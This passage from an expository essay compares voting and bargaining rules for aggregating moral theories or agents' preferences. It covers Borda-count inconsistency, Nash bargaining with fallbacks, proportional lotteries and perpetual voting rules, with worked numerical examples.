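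In his main example, a person has equal credence in two moral theories and is about to read a new argument that will favour one of them. She doesn't know which, but her credence in that theory will rise, say to 60 percent. She will then choose between a bold option and a cautious one, with these values:

| The argument favours | Bold option, on theory 1 | Bold option, on theory 2 | Cautious option, on either theory |
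|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

With two options, the Borda rule follows the theory with more credence, so she picks the bold option in both cases. Now suppose theory 1 is true. Given her credences, the argument then has a 60 percent chance of favouring theory 1, so on that theory the expected value of always being bold is

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

Always being cautious is worth 4 on theory 1. The same calculation applies to theory 2, so she follows a plan that is worse on both theories than another available plan. This argument does not require comparing units of value between the theories. Rescaling each theory's values to a common range or variance over the two options gives the same result.

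Because it may seem odd that her options depend on what she learns, Gustafsson gives a second version in which an independent chance event decides which options she faces. The bold option is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and the cautious option is worth 6 on both. She now picks the bold option only when it is worth 7 on the theory she finds more likely. With credences of 60 and 40 percent, this plan is worth 5.3 on each theory, while always choosing the cautious option is worth 6.

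The problem also arises when agents' voting strength varies. Suppose two teams vote on Monday and again on Tuesday, choosing each time between a bold option and a cautious one. Monday's bold option is worth 5 to each member of team 1 and 1 to each member of team 2. Tuesday's is worth 1 to each member of team 1 and 5 to each member of team 2. The cautious option is worth 4 to everyone on both days. If three members of team 1 and two of team 2 vote on Monday, and two members of team 1 and three of team 2 vote on Tuesday, the bold option wins both votes by 3 points to 2. Every member of both teams then gets a total of 6, but would have got 8 from two cautious decisions.

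The example with the teams doesn't need amounts of value, only that every member ranks two cautious decisions above two bold ones. It therefore avoids an objection that a defender of the Borda rule can raise against Gustafsson. His theories assign amounts of value, but MacAskill and colleagues reserve the rule for theories that don't, and for those theories his expected values would be meaningless.

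Another reply is to choose a whole plan at the start and keep to it. Gustafsson's first example has four plans, and a Borda count over them at equal credence picks caution in both cases. He objects that the person would have to ignore later moral evidence, and that nothing makes the starting moment special. He also thinks options she can no longer reach shouldn't affect what she ought to do.

These objections are much weaker when the plan is an agreement between agents. Team 2 doesn't learn on Tuesday that it was wrong about what it wanted on Monday, and the starting moment is special because that is when the teams made their promises. The agreement is hard to enforce in practice because team 2 has the votes on Tuesday and would gain by breaking it.

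Gustafsson suggests fixing an exchange rate between the theories' values and keeping it, even if the rate is arbitrary. This works for the teams too. Adding up utilities favours the bold option on Monday only if team 1's units count more than three times as much as team 2's, and on Tuesday only if the reverse is true, so no fixed rate favours it on both days. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins proposes setting the values less arbitrarily, by asking how much the person desires each option on the supposition that a given theory is true. Separate agents have no shared desires to consult, so they would have to negotiate the rate.

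### When an agent would rather leave

An agent's fallback is what it gets if it refuses to cooperate. The sum of rank scores doesn't include fallbacks, so an agent can do worse by accepting the result than by leaving. (In the three-action case with AI policies, the winning policy left one agent with nothing.)

In the earlier group of five, three agents value A, B and C at 1, 0.1 and 0, and two value them at 0, 1 and 0.1. Suppose each of the three could get 0.5 by leaving, while the other two would get 0 without the group. The Borda count picks B, which gives each of the three only 0.1, so they would do better by leaving.

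One fix uses only rankings. Each agent reports where its fallback falls in its ranking, the group removes every option that any agent ranks below its fallback, and the Borda count chooses from the rest. In this example, only A remains. But this gives every agent a veto, so agents benefit from exaggerating how good their fallbacks are, and in a large group there may be no options left.

Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, starts from the fallbacks instead. If uᵢ is agent i's utility and dᵢ is its fallback, the group picks the option or lottery with the highest product of gains,

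(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

Doubling one agent's utilities, including its fallback, doubles the product for every option, so the options' ranking stays the same. The method can therefore use strength of preference without a common scale for comparing agents' utilities. In the group of five, if A is chosen with probability p and B otherwise, the product is (0.9p − 0.4)³ × (1 − p)², which is highest when p is 7/9.

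A simpler approach gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, recommend this for an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain before they vote. Without any bargaining, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Result | Average for each of the three | Average for each of the two |
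|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | B | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Borda count after vetoes | A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Proportional chances | A 60%, B 40% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Nash bargaining | A 78%, B 22% | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Nash bargaining if every fallback is 0 | A 56%, B 44% | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Under Nash bargaining, no agent does worse on average than its fallback, provided some arrangement makes that possible. The method is also less vulnerable to added options, because if the fallbacks stay fixed, a new option can't change the result unless it becomes part of it. Nash bargaining also favours compromise. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives an example with two parties whose favourite options are each worth 1 to one party and 0 to the other, and a third option worth 0.7 to both. The third option wins if each party has at least about 30 percent of the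 weight.

The drawback is that agents who can easily leave get more. When the three agents' fallback rises from 0 to 0.5, the other two lose half of their average utility, although nobody's preferences between A, B and C have changed. Nash bargaining also needs utilities rather than rankings, and its result depends on whether the group bargains over its decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is undecided between two theories and faces two choices: where to donate a million dollars, and whether to kill one person or let two die. The donation matters most on one theory and the killing on the other. If she bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, which is worth 0 on average on both theories. If she bargains over both together, she follows each theory on the choice that matters most on that theory, which is worth 9 on both.

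Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that, because the method multiplies expected gains, it is indifferent between dividing a donation between two causes and tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole sum. Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways to apply a welfare measure. Applying it to expected totals suits a policy that will run many times. Applying it to each possible outcome and then averaging suits a single run. Under the second approach, a coin toss that leaves one side with no gain scores 0 however it lands, so dividing the money is better. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to maximising expected value across moral theories. Their case is weaker for agents who can leave, because those agents have a real fallback, while a fallback for a moral theory has to be invented.

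A lottery that gives each option a chance proportional to its votes protects minorities and needs only each agent's vote. Over ten decisions, a bloc of two out of five agents wins four on average and has a 0.6 percent chance of losing them all. The lottery also gives large majorities a reason to compromise. If a bloc with 90 percent of the votes values its favourite at 1 and the alternative at 0, its expected value from the lottery is 0.9, so it gains by agreeing to an option that both sides value at 0.95.

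The lottery's obvious drawback is that an option with one vote in a hundred wins one time in a hundred. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, and then choosing the option with the most votes. They can stipulate that imaginary delegates never notice this, but real agents soon would. The lottery also doesn't account for the agents' fallbacks. In the group of five, it gives the three agents 0.64 on average, which is enough to keep them if their fallback is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. Even with a fallback of 0.5, they would want to leave once the draw had produced B. Newberry and Ord also concede that taking decisions separately can produce a sequence that is worse than another according to every theory. Settling all future decisions in one vote would prevent this, but they consider it intractable.

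### Compensating past losers

A group can also protect minorities by keeping a record of who has lost. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) studies rules that do this across a series of votes in which people approve or reject options. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes one family of rules in which each voter's weight depends on how often the result has disappointed them.

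Suppose each of the five agents has a weight of 1 plus its number of past losses. The group of three wins the first decision by 3 to 2. Each agent in the group of two then has a weight of 2, so that group wins the second decision by 4 to 3. The group of three wins the third by 6 to 4. After ten decisions, the group of three has won six and the group of two has won four, in proportion to their sizes. With two options at a time, this is a weighted Borda count whose weights change after every vote.

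This formula isn't proportional when there are more than two blocs. If three blocs with 60, 30 and 10 percent of the agents always want different things, the smallest never wins, because its weight never catches up with the others'. Sequential Phragmén, a rule based on a nineteenth-century Swedish proposal, does better. It gives each decision a load of 1, which the winning option's supporters share, and picks the option that keeps its supporters' highest total load as low as possible. In the group of five, each win adds 1/3 to the load of each of the three agents or 1/2 to the load of each of the two. After six wins for the three and four for the two, every agent has a total load of 2.

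Chandak, Goel and Peters prove in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) that if 20 percent of the voters agree in half of the decisions, then under this rule at least a tenth of all decisions, rounded down to a whole number, have a result that at least one of those voters approves. The rule can be applied without knowing which decisions are coming. But the approving voter can differ from one decision to the next, so a group can receive its full share while each member approves only part of it.

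Chandak and colleagues also tested several such rules on the Moral Machine data. They trained a model of preferences for each of 197 countries and had the models vote on 100 decisions. Five rules designed for proportionality spread satisfaction much more evenly than choosing the most popular option each time. A single model trained on equal samples from every country made the same choice as the popular vote in 84 percent of decisions, so pooling the data did little for minorities. Because random options produced very similar preferences, they generated options that the countries disagreed on, so the benefit in everyday decisions is probably smaller.

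When agents rank more than two options, the group has to decide what counts as a loss. An agent may be happy with its second choice in one decision and not in the next. In *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences*, Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026) look for rules that are proportional wherever the line falls between acceptable and unacceptable places in a ranking. If the line is the same for all agents in a given decision, a rule given only the number of decisions can guarantee that every group that agrees throughout gets a share, meaning that some member is satisfied often enough. If each agent can have its own line, no rule can always guarantee even one acceptable result to every group large enough to deserve one. Taking turns to decide comes as close to proportionality as any rule can in the worst case. In the group of five, this again gives the blocs six decisions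 and four, but it rules out compromises that are nobody's first choice.

Compensation also creates new ways to cheat. Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional rule of this kind can remove every incentive to misreport. With weights based on losses, an agent can pretend to dislike an option that is certain to win and so gain extra weight in the next vote. These rules also count every decision equally unless the group adds weights for importance. Whoever sets the agenda could therefore reduce a minority's weight in an important vote by letting it win several trivial ones just before.
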